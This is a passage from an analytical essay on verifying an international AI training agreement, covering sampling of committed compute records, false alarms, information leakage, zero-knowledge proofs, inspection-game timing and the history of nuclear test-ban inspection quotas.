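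The main technical dispute among readers of Cankaya's draft was whether exact repetition is practical. One argued that a single unpredictable component in the software would break it. Cankaya answered that several widely used programs for running finished models already give identical results under fixed conditions. The critic accepted this for running models but not for training them. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and auditing them after training until methods for checking training are ready. That leaves a large gap for Daley's agreement, which is entirely about training runs.

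### False alarms in a batch

One wrongly flagged record is enough to cause a false alarm for a whole batch. If the inspector wrongly flags one in 1,000 innocent records, the chance of a false alarm on 206 records is 1 − 0.999^206, or about 19%. With one such inspection every quarter, a compliant state would face at least one false alarm in 56% of years. A verifier that initially put the chance of a violation at 1 in 10 should raise it to only about 1 in 3 after an alarm.

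Separate verdicts would produce just as many errors, but the verifier would know which record caused each one. After a failed batch verdict, it knows only that something is wrong among the 206 records, which is a weak basis for accusing anyone.

The enclosure can remove some false alarms before it releases anything by re-examining every flagged record and keeping the flag only if a second check also flags it. If the errors are random, it will then wrongly flag about one innocent record in a million, and the risk of a false alarm in the batch falls to 0.02%. But the inspector also has to recognise each bad record twice. If it recognises one 80% of the time, it does so twice only 64% of the time, and the sample needed for 90% detection rises from 258 records to 322. A second check doesn't help with an innocent job that the inspector misreads every time.

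The enclosure could instead raise the alarm only if it flags at least two records. With 206 records, this cuts the false-alarm rate from 19% to about 2%, but the chance of catching the violation falls from 90% to 64%. Examining 336 records brings that chance back to 90%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. Neither change releases more answers. But a cheater that can fit the whole run into one record would never set off the alarm.

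### A reserve for follow-up questions

When an alarm survives these filters, the verifier has to find the record that caused it. It can ask for a verdict on half of the sample, then on half of whichever part contains the problem, and so on. This narrows the search from 206 records to 103, 52, 26, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 in eight verdicts. If several records are bad, the method still finds one of them.

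A ninth verdict, on the last record alone, is worth having. Whenever one half passes, the verifier infers that the problem is in the other half. If the original alarm was a random error, this inference can lead the verifier to a record that the inspector never flagged.

Finding the record also reveals information about an honest state. Both sides note when each string arrives, so a verifier that traces an alarm to one string learns when the unusual job ran.

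The agreement therefore needs a reserve of queries for following up alarms, and a ladder of steps that both sides have accepted in advance. Without the ladder, the inspected party may face demands that nobody agreed to. Cankaya says that the two sides must settle on a procedure with rising levels of disclosure that always ends by attributing the problem to technical error or malice, but he leaves its content open. One possible ladder looks like this:

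| Step | What happens | Verdicts released |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examination | The computers look again at flagged records before releasing the batch verdict | 0 |
| Location | The verifier halves the sample until one record remains, then asks about that record alone | Up to 9 |
| Explanation | The inspected party explains the record, and the enclosure tests the explanation with questions from an agreed list | Up to 5 |
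| Reading by people | A small team that both sides have approved reads the record | No fixed number |

One alarm can use up to 14 verdicts before people have to read anything. Four batch verdicts a year plus a reserve for two alarms makes a budget of 4 + 28 = 32 yes/no answers, compared with 824 for four samples with separate verdicts. Even without re-examination, a compliant state would have three or more false alarms in about one year in 45.

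Some problems can be settled without every step of the ladder. In the draft, an inspected party fails the check outright if it cannot produce the data behind a string, or if the data it produces do not match the string. If the data match but repeating the computation gives a different result, the inspected party may have lied about the job or the equipment may have malfunctioned, and the two sides have to investigate.

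Another reader of Cankaya's draft objected that a cheater does not have to evade the samples. It can stay within the normal rate of false alarms, so that the verifier gets used to dismissing anomalies. This is a strong objection to any scheme in which the verifier only counts alarms. It is weaker if the verifier traces each alarm to a particular record, because a hidden run would eventually leave the inspected party with a specific job to explain. But a cheater could also plant odd, innocent records to use up the reserve before it starts the forbidden run. An alarm that comes after the reserve has run out should therefore go straight to the last step, so that the inspected party loses more secrecy by exhausting the reserve.

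The verifier may also have to convince other governments that cheating occurred. Cryptographers faced a similar problem with protocols that deter cheating by catching it with a known probability. In the basic version, the victim notices the cheating but cannot prove it to anyone else (Kolesnikov and Malozemoff, 2015, *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*). *Calling out Cheaters*, by Asharov and Orlandi, introduced a version that gives the victim a proof any outsider can check. In an AI agreement, a signed string that the inspected party cannot match would come close to such a proof. A verdict that a job was forbidden would convince outsiders only if they trusted the computers in the enclosure.

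### Deliberate faults

Requiring all the computers to agree before releasing a verdict protects the inspected party, but it also creates a small leak. The verifier controls one of the computers, which sees the secret records. If the verifier has programmed it to give a wrong verdict whenever a certain facility appears in the data, the computers disagree and release no verdict. The missing verdict reveals to the verifier that the facility is in the data, much as a provoked abort would.

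Cryptographers have known about this weakness for decades. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, described how an attacker could disturb a device such as a smart card and learn bits of its secret key from whether it still answered correctly, even if the device checked its result before releasing it. In *Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols*, Huang, Katz and Evans propose a faster way for two parties to compute on their private data. The two parties run the computation twice and compare the results, and the researchers accept that a dishonest party may learn one extra bit of its choice. According to *McFIL* (2023), an attacker can extract such a bit each time the parties run the protocol.

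Cankaya likewise counts one bit per deliberate fault, and he wants the two sides to agree on a rate of faults above which they become suspicious. But the verifier's computer can also choose which output to spoil, and the choice carries information. If an agreement tolerates up to three faults among 1,000 outputs, the number of possible patterns is

1 + 1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000,

or about 167 million. Singling out one pattern takes about 27 bits, nine times as many as a count of one bit per fault would suggest. The next table gives the same calculation for other allowances, including the 32 outputs of the yearly budget above.

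| Faults tolerated | Most that the pattern can reveal among 1,000 outputs | Among 32 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 bits | 5 bits |
| 2 | 19 bits | 9 bits |
| 3 | 27 bits | 12 bits |

Batch verdicts also reduce this leak, because there are fewer outputs to spoil. With up to three faults, 32 yes/no answers can reveal about 42 bits a year, counting both verdicts and faults, compared with 32 bits without faults. The roughly 10 extra bits are not trivial, since Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits from the enclosure could matter.

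The inspected party can also send information out of its data centre by choosing where faults occur. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips suffers about 96 real hardware failures a day. If the operator fakes failures at that rate and chooses where each response breaks off, each failure can carry about 13 bits, and together they can carry roughly a kilobit a day. The estimate leaves out the choice of which response to interrupt, which could carry more information. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the network device inject fake failures that outsiders cannot tell from real ones.

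Tolerating faults weakens detection as well as secrecy. A cheating party would have its computer spoil an output when the correct verdict is "not compliant". If a year has four batch verdicts and the agreement tolerates three faults, the cheater could suppress the verdicts for three quarters of the year. The two sides should therefore repeat a spoiled check on the same records until the computers agree, and count every attempt as an output.

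They could instead let two computers out of three decide. The verifier's computer could then no longer leak secrets by blocking answers. But the inspected party's computer and the third party's could outvote it and certify a violation as compliant, so the verifier would have to trust the third party a great deal. A third computer helps the investigation under either rule, because it can show which of the other two gave the odd result.

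### Fixed questions and fewer options

Agreeing on a list of questions in advance keeps a hostile verifier from using its questions to extract secrets. It also strengthens an accusation, because both sides have already accepted what a "no" means. But the list makes cheating harder to detect, because the cheater knows the questions. If the only question is whether a job trained a model above the threshold, the cheater will split its run into jobs that each stay below it. The parties can limit the damage by adding questions at fixed intervals and applying them to old records, so that a cheater has to guess what the verifier will ask later.

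Reducing the possible answers from four to two halves the ceiling, but the enclosure then has to report "unsure" as one of the other answers. Suppose the inspector is unsure about 2% of honest records. If "unsure" counts as "not compliant", a batch of 206 records will cause a false alarm 98% of the time. If it counts as "compliant", a cheater will try to make its records hard to read, and if it succeeds with half of the bad ones, the chance of catching the violation falls from 90% to about 66%. A better rule is for the enclosure to count the unsure records internally and raise the alarm only when there are far more than usual.

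### Noise in the answers

Statisticians protect individuals in a database by adding random noise to the answers they publish. The standard measure of this protection is differential privacy. Under the definition in *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020), if two databases differ in one person's data, the probability of any given result from one is at most e^ε (epsilon) times its probability from the other, plus a small allowance δ. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about a single person. For a log, the same definition applies to records instead of people.

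Adding noise to each verdict works badly for an inspection. If the enclosure flips 10% of the 206 verdicts at random, the verdicts can reveal at most about 109 bits instead of 206. But the sample contains only about two bad records on average, and the noise adds about 20 false ones, so the verifier could hardly tell a violation from a clean log.

Adding noise to a total works better. Suppose the enclosure reads all 1,000 records, counts the bad ones, adds random noise, positive or negative, with an average size of 1.8, and raises the alarm if the result exceeds 7. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, the usual choice for this purpose, a compliant log sets off the alarm 1% of the time and a log with 10 bad records sets it off 90% of the time. Changing any one record alters the probability of an alarm by a factor of at most 1.74.

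However, the protection works by limiting how much any single record can affect the answer, so a violation in one record also has little effect. The alarm goes off only 16% of the time if the run touches five records, and 2% of the time if it touches one. No choice of noise can avoid this. When δ is zero, raising the probability of an alarm from 1% on a clean log to 90% requires the bad records to multiply it by 90. Ten records can do this if each multiplies it by about 1.57, but one record would have to multiply it by 90 on its own.

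States also keep secrets that span many records. A guarantee about one job gives almost no protection to a military programme that accounts for 200 of the jobs. Noise weakens an accusation too, because the accused can always blame it for the alarm. The verifier would need a follow-up check without noise, which removes the protection for any record it examines.

*The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* estimates that answering k queries weakens the privacy guarantee by a factor of about √k. The sparse vector technique reduces this loss when most answers are uninteresting. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (2016) describes how it adds noise to both a threshold and each query's result, then reports only whether the result is above or below the threshold. The privacy loss then grows only with the number of answers above the threshold. That would suit a treaty,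 in which nearly every answer should be "no alarm".

Alarms must still count against the budget. In *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015) examined versions of the technique that were claimed to protect privacy no matter how many alarms they reported. They found an error in the earlier proofs and showed that these versions do not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. A negotiator should distrust any design that doesn't count alarms against the budget.

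Capping the number of alarms can give part of the same benefit without noise. A year of weekly yes/no verdicts can reveal up to 52 bits. If the verdicts stop for an investigation after the second alarm, only 1,379 patterns are possible, and they reveal at most about 10 bits. The cap doesn't reduce detection up to the second alarm, but the verifier gets no verdicts from then until the investigation ends.

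### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs would let the inspected party prove on its own computer that its committed records satisfy a rule. The verifier would then have no computer near the secrets with which to stage faults. Cankaya treats such proofs as his plan B, in case they become practical enough to replace the enclosure. One proof could cover a batch and release a single bit. However, the inspected party could withhold a proof and claim that its software failed, so a missing proof would be a reason to investigate but not proof of a violation.

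Speed limits the use of these proofs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, reading 16 tokens took about 525 seconds on 32 processor threads, excluding preparation and verification. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) needed 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but that covers only the main operations, not a complete proof. Checking the result took less than half a second.

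Sampling makes even slow proofs useful. Cankaya uses an older figure of 803 seconds per proof for a model of the same size. At that speed, a cluster of 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day by setting aside 100 chips. If none of the proofs failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. But Cankaya assumes that the cluster answers 17 billion requests a day, so that limit still allows nearly 5 million violations. How reassuring this is depends on how much harm a cheater could do with that many requests.

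Proving how a model was trained is much harder. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image-recognition network, so proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. They avoid this by testing the finished model. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test material, and the trainer proves the model's score on it. Because the trainer commits first, it can't adjust the model to the test. Cankaya's design for records uses the same order for the same reason.

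The method can show what a declared model does, but it can't show that nobody trained an undeclared model. It also requires the model's architecture to be public, and it tests a copy whose weights the trainer has rounded to whole numbers. The auditor also learns the score, which can carry about 20 bits if it is between 0 and 1 with six decimal places. An agreement should therefore have the proof show only that the score falls within a permitted range.

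Faster methods tend to give up secrecy. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a computation in about 6 milliseconds, whereas a full zero-knowledge proof for the same 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. But each proof from the faster method is about 3.4 megabytes and consists mostly of the model's weights and internal values, so rival states could hardly use it on models they want to protect.

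Some rules can't be checked in zero knowledge for a different reason. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can verify in zero knowledge all claims whose truth depends on an outside source, such as a person's judgment or a laboratory test, even if the verifier has plenty of time. In one example, a company says that its secret molecule passes a laboratory's tests. A dishonest company could pick any molecule and invent the results. To catch it, the verifier would have to ask the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure.

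The problem disappears if the outside source signs its answers, because the proof can then include the signatures without showing what they refer to. But both sides have to trust the source, which sees the secret. In an AI agreement, the source might be an expert who judges whether a job served a forbidden purpose. The expert would have to read the record, so the two governments would again need a person or sealed machine that both trust with the record.

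## Spending the budget over time

The budget of 32 answers is a yearly total, so the inspected party can wait until it runs out. That party supplies the data for every check, so it always knows how many the verifier has left. If the verifier uses the last one in September, a forbidden run that starts in October cannot be checked until the budget refills in January. The verifier therefore has to decide when to check as well as how often.

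### Dresher's game

Dresher (1962) analysed this problem for the American research organisation RAND in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. His examples were items from an assembly line under a limit on arms production, and seismic events under a nuclear test ban. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) call it the earliest known inspection game of its kind.

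The game has n periods, and the verifier has m inspections to spread over them. In each period, the verifier decides whether to inspect while the inspected party decides whether to cheat. The inspected party can cheat at most once in the whole game. If it cheats in an inspected period, the verifier always catches it and scores 1. If it cheats in any other period, the verifier scores −1. If it never cheats, the verifier scores 0. The inspected party's score is the negative of the verifier's, and it sees every inspection. For a computing log, a period could be a month, and an inspection could be a session that examines enough of that month's records to expose any violation in it.

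With two months and one inspection, the solution takes a few lines. Let p be the probability that the verifier inspects in the first month. If the inspected party cheats at once, the verifier scores 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, or 2p − 1 on average. If the inspected party waits, it will find with probability p that the inspection is gone, and it can then cheat safely in the second month. Otherwise the verifier still has its inspection, and the inspected party complies. Waiting therefore gives the verifier an average of −p. The verifier does best when the two options are worth the same to the other side:

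2p − 1 = −p, so p = 1/3.

The verifier should inspect in the first month one time in three, which gives it an average score of −1/3. If it tossed a coin instead, the inspected party would wait, and half the time the verifier would have already used its inspection. Its average score would then fall to −1/2.

Longer games build on shorter ones. With three months and one inspection, using the inspection at once leaves two unprotected months, worth −1, while holding it leaves the two-month game, worth −1/3. The same calculation then gives p = 1/4 and a score of −1/2. Dresher found the general value,

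v = −C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. Von Stengel proves a broader formula that reduces to this one when the loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating. The chance of inspecting in the current month is then half of 1 + v.

The next table applies the formula to a year of 12 months. The figures are illustrations.

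| Inspections in the budget | Chance of inspecting in the first month | Verifier's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | −0.85 |
| 3 | 22% | −0.55 |
| 5 | 35% | −0.29 |
| 7 | 45% | −0.10 |
| 9 | 49% | −0.01 |

Going from three inspections to seven removes more than four-fifths of the expected loss. Each of the first three inspections improves the score by about 0.15, and the eighth improves it by less than 0.06. The verifier also uses its inspections more slowly than an even pace. With seven inspections for 12 months, the best plan has a 45% chance of inspecting in the first month, compared with 58% at an even pace, because running out early is so harmful.

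### Complying while waiting

In the two-month game without an announcement, the inspected party also randomises, cheating in the first month one time in three. Overall, it cheats in five games out of nine, and the verifier catches it in one of the nine. Under inspector leadership, it complies while the inspection remains, so it cheats only if the verifier used the inspection in the first month, which happens in one game out of three.

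In the 12-month game, the scores in the table therefore also show how often the verifier runs out of inspections before the last month. This happens in 55% of years with three inspections and in 10% with seven. The inspected party cheats in those years, but the verifier never catches it because all the cheating takes place after the last inspection.

Dresher counts a caught violation as a success, but von Stengel's later version counts it as a loss for the verifier too. If that loss is half as large as the loss from a missed violation, and the verifier has seven inspections for 12 months, von Stengel's formulas give an average loss of 0.69 without commitment and 0.10 with it. The gap is this large because a verifier that loses by finding violations will use an inspection only if it thinks cheating is fairly likely, and without commitment the inspected party cheats that often.

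But this compliance is fragile, because the inspected party holds back only while waiting for the inspections to run out is worth as much as cheating now. In the first month of the seven-inspection plan, cheating would succeed 55% of the time and fail 45%, for an average gain of 0.10. Avenhaus and Krieger show that, with two periods and one inspection, no penalty fully removes the incentive to cheat. If d is the gain from undetected cheating and b the loss from being caught, the inspected party's expected gain is d²/(2d + b), which shrinks as b grows but never reaches zero. When b is four times d, the expected gain is still a sixth of d.

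Much of this advantage comes from seeing the inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger compare the game with one in which the inspected party learns nothing until the end. When d equals b, the party's expected gain is a third of d if it sees the inspections as they happen and zero if it doesn't.

### Violations that continue

A state that cheats once without being caught may cheat again. Von Stengel allows a set number of violations, each with its own value. The game ends when the verifier catches the inspected party, which keeps what it gained from earlier violations. He suggests that the last theft of nuclear material needed for a bomb may be the most valuable.

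A verifier never learns whether it missed a violation in a month it didn't inspect, so it couldn't use a plan that depended on knowing this. Von Stengel proves that the best plan depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. With three periods and one inspection, the verifier inspects in the first period with probability 1/4, whether the other side can commit one violation or up to two of equal value. Allowing the second violation lowers the verifier's average score from −1/2 to −3/4.

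Von Stengel shows that the result fails unless the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. If a treaty imposes the same sanction for the first week of an illegal training run as for the last, but most of the run's value comes at the end, the verifier's best plan depends on how far the run has got, which the verifier can't know.

Longer training runs are easier to deter. Suppose a forbidden run takes three months and is worthless until it is complete. With three inspections in the year, the inspected party can use the time after the last inspection only if the inspections run out with at least three months left in the year. That happens in 28% of years, compared with 55% for a run that takes one month. With seven inspections, the figure for the three-month run is about 1%.

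The best time to use a check also depends on what happens after a violation is caught. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes a smuggler with 20 truckloads of toxic waste, who each day can dump one in the river or dispose of it legally for half the fine. The inspector can inspect on only one of the 20 days, and a smuggler who is caught pays the fine and carries on. The inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/2, even though the smuggler can then dump the rest without risk. In von Stengel's game, which ends when a violation is caught, a verifier with one inspection in 20 periods would use it in the first with probability 1/21 if loss equals gain. Ferguson and Melolidakis consider von Stengel's version the better model of arms control. It would suit an AI agreement in which discovery leads to much closer monitoring. If discovery leads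 only to a fine, the verifier has less reason to save its checks for later.

### When the inspection misses or the penalty is unknown

Dresher assumed that an inspection always exposes a violation in progress. Suppose it does so only 80% of the time, and the inspected party loses as much from being caught as it gains from an undetected violation. It then loses 0.6 on average by cheating during an inspection, instead of 1. With this lower penalty in von Stengel's formula, the verifier's expected loss over 12 months rises from 0.55 to 0.62 with three inspections, and from 0.10 to 0.19 with seven. The proportional increase is larger with seven because, with that many inspections, the verifier relies on the penalty to make the inspected party wait.

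False alarms are harder to include. Avenhaus and Krieger solve the game with both misses and false alarms only for a verifier with a single inspection.

The penalty is the most uncertain input, and Avenhaus warns that the best plans for inspections over time are sensitive to their assumptions. With seven inspections in 12 months, the chance of inspecting in the first month should be 58% if the inspected party loses nothing by being caught beyond the failed attempt. It should be 45% if the loss from being caught equals the gain from succeeding, and 20% if the loss is four times the gain.

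Overestimating the penalty does more damage than underestimating it. If the verifier assumes a loss of four times the gain when the two are actually equal, it has only a 20% chance of inspecting in the first month, and cheating at once is worth at least 0.6 instead of the 0.1 it would be worth under the right plan. If the verifier makes the opposite mistake, it runs out of inspections early in 10% of years instead of about 0.1%. A verifier that is unsure should therefore plan as if the penalty were light.

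A verifier can also avoid estimating the penalty for cheating. Avenhaus and Krieger use games to study how soon a verifier can detect cheating, assuming that the inspected party will cheat. The best plans then depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. This approach does not identify the fewest inspections that would deter cheating, but it suits a verifier whose main concern is early warning.

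### Records that the verifier can examine later

In Dresher's game, a violation in a month without an inspection can never be caught later. That is roughly true of site visits, where inspectors see only what is there on the day. In Cankaya's design, however, the verifier can still have the committed records examined later, as long as both sides have kept their data.

In the same game of two months and one inspection, the verifier could instead wait until both months' records are committed, then inspect one month at random. The inspected party would have to decide whether to cheat before knowing which month will be inspected. A cheater would be caught half the time, so if the loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected, cheating has an average payoff of zero, compared with 1/3 in the original game.

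In general, m inspections drawn at random from n completed months catch a single violation with probability m/n. The benefit depends on how close the budget already is to the deterrence threshold:

| Inspections in 12 months | Loss compared with gain | Expected gain from cheating, Dresher's game | Expected gain from cheating, inspections drawn at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Equal | 0.55 | 0.50 |
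| 6 | Equal | 0.18 | 0 |
| 7 | Equal | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | Four times as large | 0.22 | 0 |

With three inspections and a light penalty, drawing at the end hardly helps, because a 25% chance of detection is too low to deter cheating whatever the timing. These figures are also illustrative, and they assume that each inspection covers one month. But a batch verdict can cover a sample from the whole year's log, so a single answer in December could provide evidence about every month.

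A verifier that saves its whole budget for December may find a run in February's records only after the new model has been in use for most of the year. By then the other government may be able to absorb the penalty, which makes b smaller. So the verifier should spend part of its budget checking new records promptly and keep some of it for old ones.

Suppose each quarter's log resembles the invented one, with 1,000 records, 10 of them bad if there is a run. The verifier asks for one batch verdict a quarter, covering 206 records from the latest quarter and 50 previously unexamined records from each of the three quarters before it. The verifier has a 90% chance of catching a run in the first verdict after it happens, and a nearly 99% chance of having caught it after three more quarters. This still takes only four routine verdicts a year. But the inspector has to read 356 records per batch instead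 of 206, which raises the risk of a false alarm from 19% to 30% if it wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000 and doesn't re-examine flagged records.

This works only if the inspected party must keep its data well past the next refill of the budget. If it could delete the year's data every January, a December violation would again be safe from detection whenever the verifier had run out of checks.

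### Timing, carry-over and refresh

For record checks, the two sides should make each month's joint random draw only after the inspected party has committed to that month's records. For visits, the verifier has to keep the result secret until its inspectors arrive, and prove afterwards that it followed the draw.

Von Stengel suggests that the treaty set an overall frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number, with a public random device deciding each case. If a cheater would lose as much when caught as it would gain when not caught, an inspection chance of just over 50% each month makes cheating unprofitable in every month, including the last. This takes about six inspections a year on average, while a fixed budget of six leaves an 18% chance of running out early. If the loss is four times the gain, a monthly chance of just over 20% is enough, or about 2.4 inspections a year.

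But a frequency sets no maximum, and the inspected party wants one to protect its secrets. With a 50% chance of inspection each month, the verifier makes more than nine inspections in about 2% of years. A cap of nine would prevent this, and the verifier would reach it before the last month in only about 3% of years. A high cap combined with a frequency therefore seems better for visits than a small fixed number.

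Unused checks should stay available until the end of the budget period. Suppose a treaty allows one inspection per quarter, and unused inspections lapse. Under Dresher's odds, the verifier has a 50% chance of using each inspection before the last month of the quarter, so in about 94% of years at least one quarter ends with an unprotected month. If the verifier can use the four inspections at any time in the year, it runs out early in only 42% of years.

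At the end of the year, any remaining checks could lapse or carry over. If they lapse, the verifier may run unnecessary checks in December, each of which can leak secrets. If they accumulate without limit, the verifier could save several years' worth and use them all on one week's activity, reconstructing that week in detail. The parties could allow a small carry-over, perhaps a quarter of the annual budget, and count it towards the leakage the inspected party has agreed to accept.

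A common end date also helps a cheater plan, so the parties could split six inspections into two budgets of three, one starting in January and the other in July. If the verifier follows Dresher's odds for each, both are empty at once in only about 4% of years, compared with the 18% for a single budget of six. These figures count only months with no risk of inspection. When one budget is empty, the chance of inspection under the other may still be low enough to tempt a cheater who no longer expects a completely safe month. The verifier would then have to raise the odds under the remaining budget, which would use it up faster.

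How quickly the budget can refill depends on how long the secrets stay valuable. Suppose the inspected party will tolerate leaks worth 100 fresh bits at any one time, and leaked information loses half its value every H years. If the leaks come at a steady rate, the old and new ones together stay within the limit as long as the yearly leakage is at most

100 × ln 2 / H, or about 69/H bits.

If the half-life H is one year, as it might be for training schedules, the parties can allow 69 bits of leakage a year; if it is two years, they can allow 35. The budget of 32 yes/no answers can reveal up to 42 bits a year when the agreement tolerates three faults, so it fits only if the secrets lose half their value within about 20 months. If the half-life is four years, the allowance is 17 bits, and the parties would have to reduce the follow-up reserve or remove questions related to the longer-lived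 secrets.

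## How treaties have fixed the number of inspections

Negotiators have argued over inspection quotas for decades, mostly without calculations like these. Their longest argument about a single number ran from 1958 to 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree how often foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

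### Earthquakes that might be bombs

Nuclear tests in the air or the sea were fairly easy to detect. An underground explosion deep enough to trap its debris could be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves, and earthquakes produce those too. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that experts at the time accepted only one way of telling the two apart. The first wave from an explosion should push the ground up at every distant station, whereas the first wave from an earthquake should pull it down at some of them. The direction is hard to read when the signal is weak, so many small events would remain ambiguous. To identify those, someone had to visit the site and look for signs such as radioactive debris.

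When experts from both sides met in Geneva in July 1958, they had data from only one underground nuclear test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons. They recommended a world network of 160 to 170 land stations. Its British designer, Sir William Penney, believed that it would identify 90% of the earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. The remaining 10% would need inspection, which the Soviet experts estimated at 20 events a year and the Americans at 100. The experts also did not settle who would decide whether to inspect. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event that stayed unidentified, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

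The estimates rose in January 1959, when the Americans reported that, judging by new tests in Nevada, earthquakes matching an explosion of a given size were perhaps 10 to 15 times as common as they had thought. Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like 5-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. Albert Latter of RAND calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavity could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300. An American review panel thought a factor of ten more likely. The Soviet side asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat.

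### From twenty inspections to seven

In February 1960 the United States gave up its demand to inspect every unidentified seismic event and proposed a quota. The ban would cover underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons. Inspectors would probably visit 30% of the unidentified events, which American officials thought was enough to deter cheating. They expected this to mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and the same number in the United States and Britain together.

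Twenty is 30% of about 67, so they must have expected roughly 67 ambiguous events. If inspectors chose among these at random, a single secret test would have a 30% chance of a visit. By the threshold formula for deterrence, that would deter a government only if it would lose more than 2.3 times as much by being caught as it would gain by escaping notice.

Moscow accepted the magnitude limit a month later but not the quota. It held that the number was a political matter, and by 1961 it was offering three inspections. Meanwhile, researchers found that the American estimates relied on extrapolation from earthquake records of 1932 and 1936. With better data, the estimated yearly number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 fell from 100 to about 40, and by August 1962 American officials expected only 10 to 15 of them to remain unidentified.

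The next table gives the chance that a random choice of events would include one particular secret test. The figures are illustrations.

| Ambiguous events in a year | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (the highest estimate of 1962) | 20% | 47% | 100% |
| 67 (implied by the proposal of 1960) | 4% | 10% | 30% |
| 100 (the American estimate of 1958) | 3% | 7% | 20% |

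If Washington had kept to its 30% rule, the new estimate would have given it three to five inspections, close to what Moscow was offering. One argument against keeping the rule was that in 1962 the Americans also dropped the magnitude limit so that the ban would cover smaller tests, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. By the revised count, about 170 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year exceeded magnitude 4.0.

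The number of inspections the United States requested fell from 20 to a range of 12 to 20, and then in the autumn of 1962 to between 8 and 10. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, understood from his deputy foreign minister that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, would settle for two to four. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that Dean had mentioned only 8 to 10, and that he had hoped the Soviet side would make a matching move. Khrushchev kept to two or three, and wrote that he thought inspection unnecessary and had accepted it only to reach an agreement. In June 1963 Kennedy told the West German chancellor that Khrushchev was offended, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, June 24, between President Kennedy and German Chancellor Adenauer*.

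Soviet diplomats also asked how the Americans arrived at their numbers. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, Nikolai Fedorenko wanted to know exactly how many fewer inspections Washington would need if it had more automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. William Foster, the American arms control director, doubted that an exact relationship existed and added that the number also depended on political judgment. Fedorenko replied that Washington had just halved its request, and that this showed the earlier figure had no foundation. The Americans received no credit for a real concession. Openly tying the quota to the number of unidentified events might have avoided this, because better seismology would then have lowered the quota automatically. The parties would still have had to agree on which events counted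 as unidentified, which a joint working group had failed to do in 1959.

Foster's own objection to three inspections was that the verifier would have to save one almost until the end of the year, leaving two for all the months before. Dresher's inspection game, published a year before Foster objected, supports this objection. In the game, a verifier with three inspections for 12 months runs out early in more than half of years.

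### The number of what?

In March 1963 Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, remarked that the talks had produced no satisfactory answer to "the number of what?" Charles Stelle, the American delegate in Geneva, gave Washington's answer a few days later, as recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963). Each of the seven inspections would cover an ellipse of up to 500 square kilometres. The team would have about 20 to 28 members, including 14 technical experts from the other nuclear side. The host could send an equal number of observers. The team could fly low over the area, search the ground and drill, provided that its leader announced the drilling within five weeks.

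The host could exclude a sensitive defence installation from the search. The inspecting side could then continue the inspection around it, or cancel without using up one of its seven inspections. If it thought the host was abusing the exclusion, it could withdraw from the treaty. The American plan also included seven sealed seismic stations in the Soviet Union, and foreign staff would collect data from each one up to eight times a year. That could add 56 station visits a year to the seven inspections, so the quota was a poor measure of how many foreigners would travel through the country.

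Seven ellipses cover 3,500 square kilometres, or about one part in 6,400 of Soviet territory. Moscow worried that the Americans would choose their locations. Khrushchev wanted to limit inspections to earthquake regions. Kennedy refused because tremors are most suspicious where earthquakes are rare. He conceded that such a place might also contain a secret installation, but thought some arrangement could handle such cases.

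The American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, had already predicted the outcome in July 1962. He doubted that Khrushchev would accept more than one or two inspections a year and thought he would probably accept none, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their last talks. He believed Khrushchev feared that inspections would reveal where his missiles were, but cared even more about hiding how weak he was. Britain had refused inspections between the wars partly to hide its own weakness.

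### A treaty without underground tests

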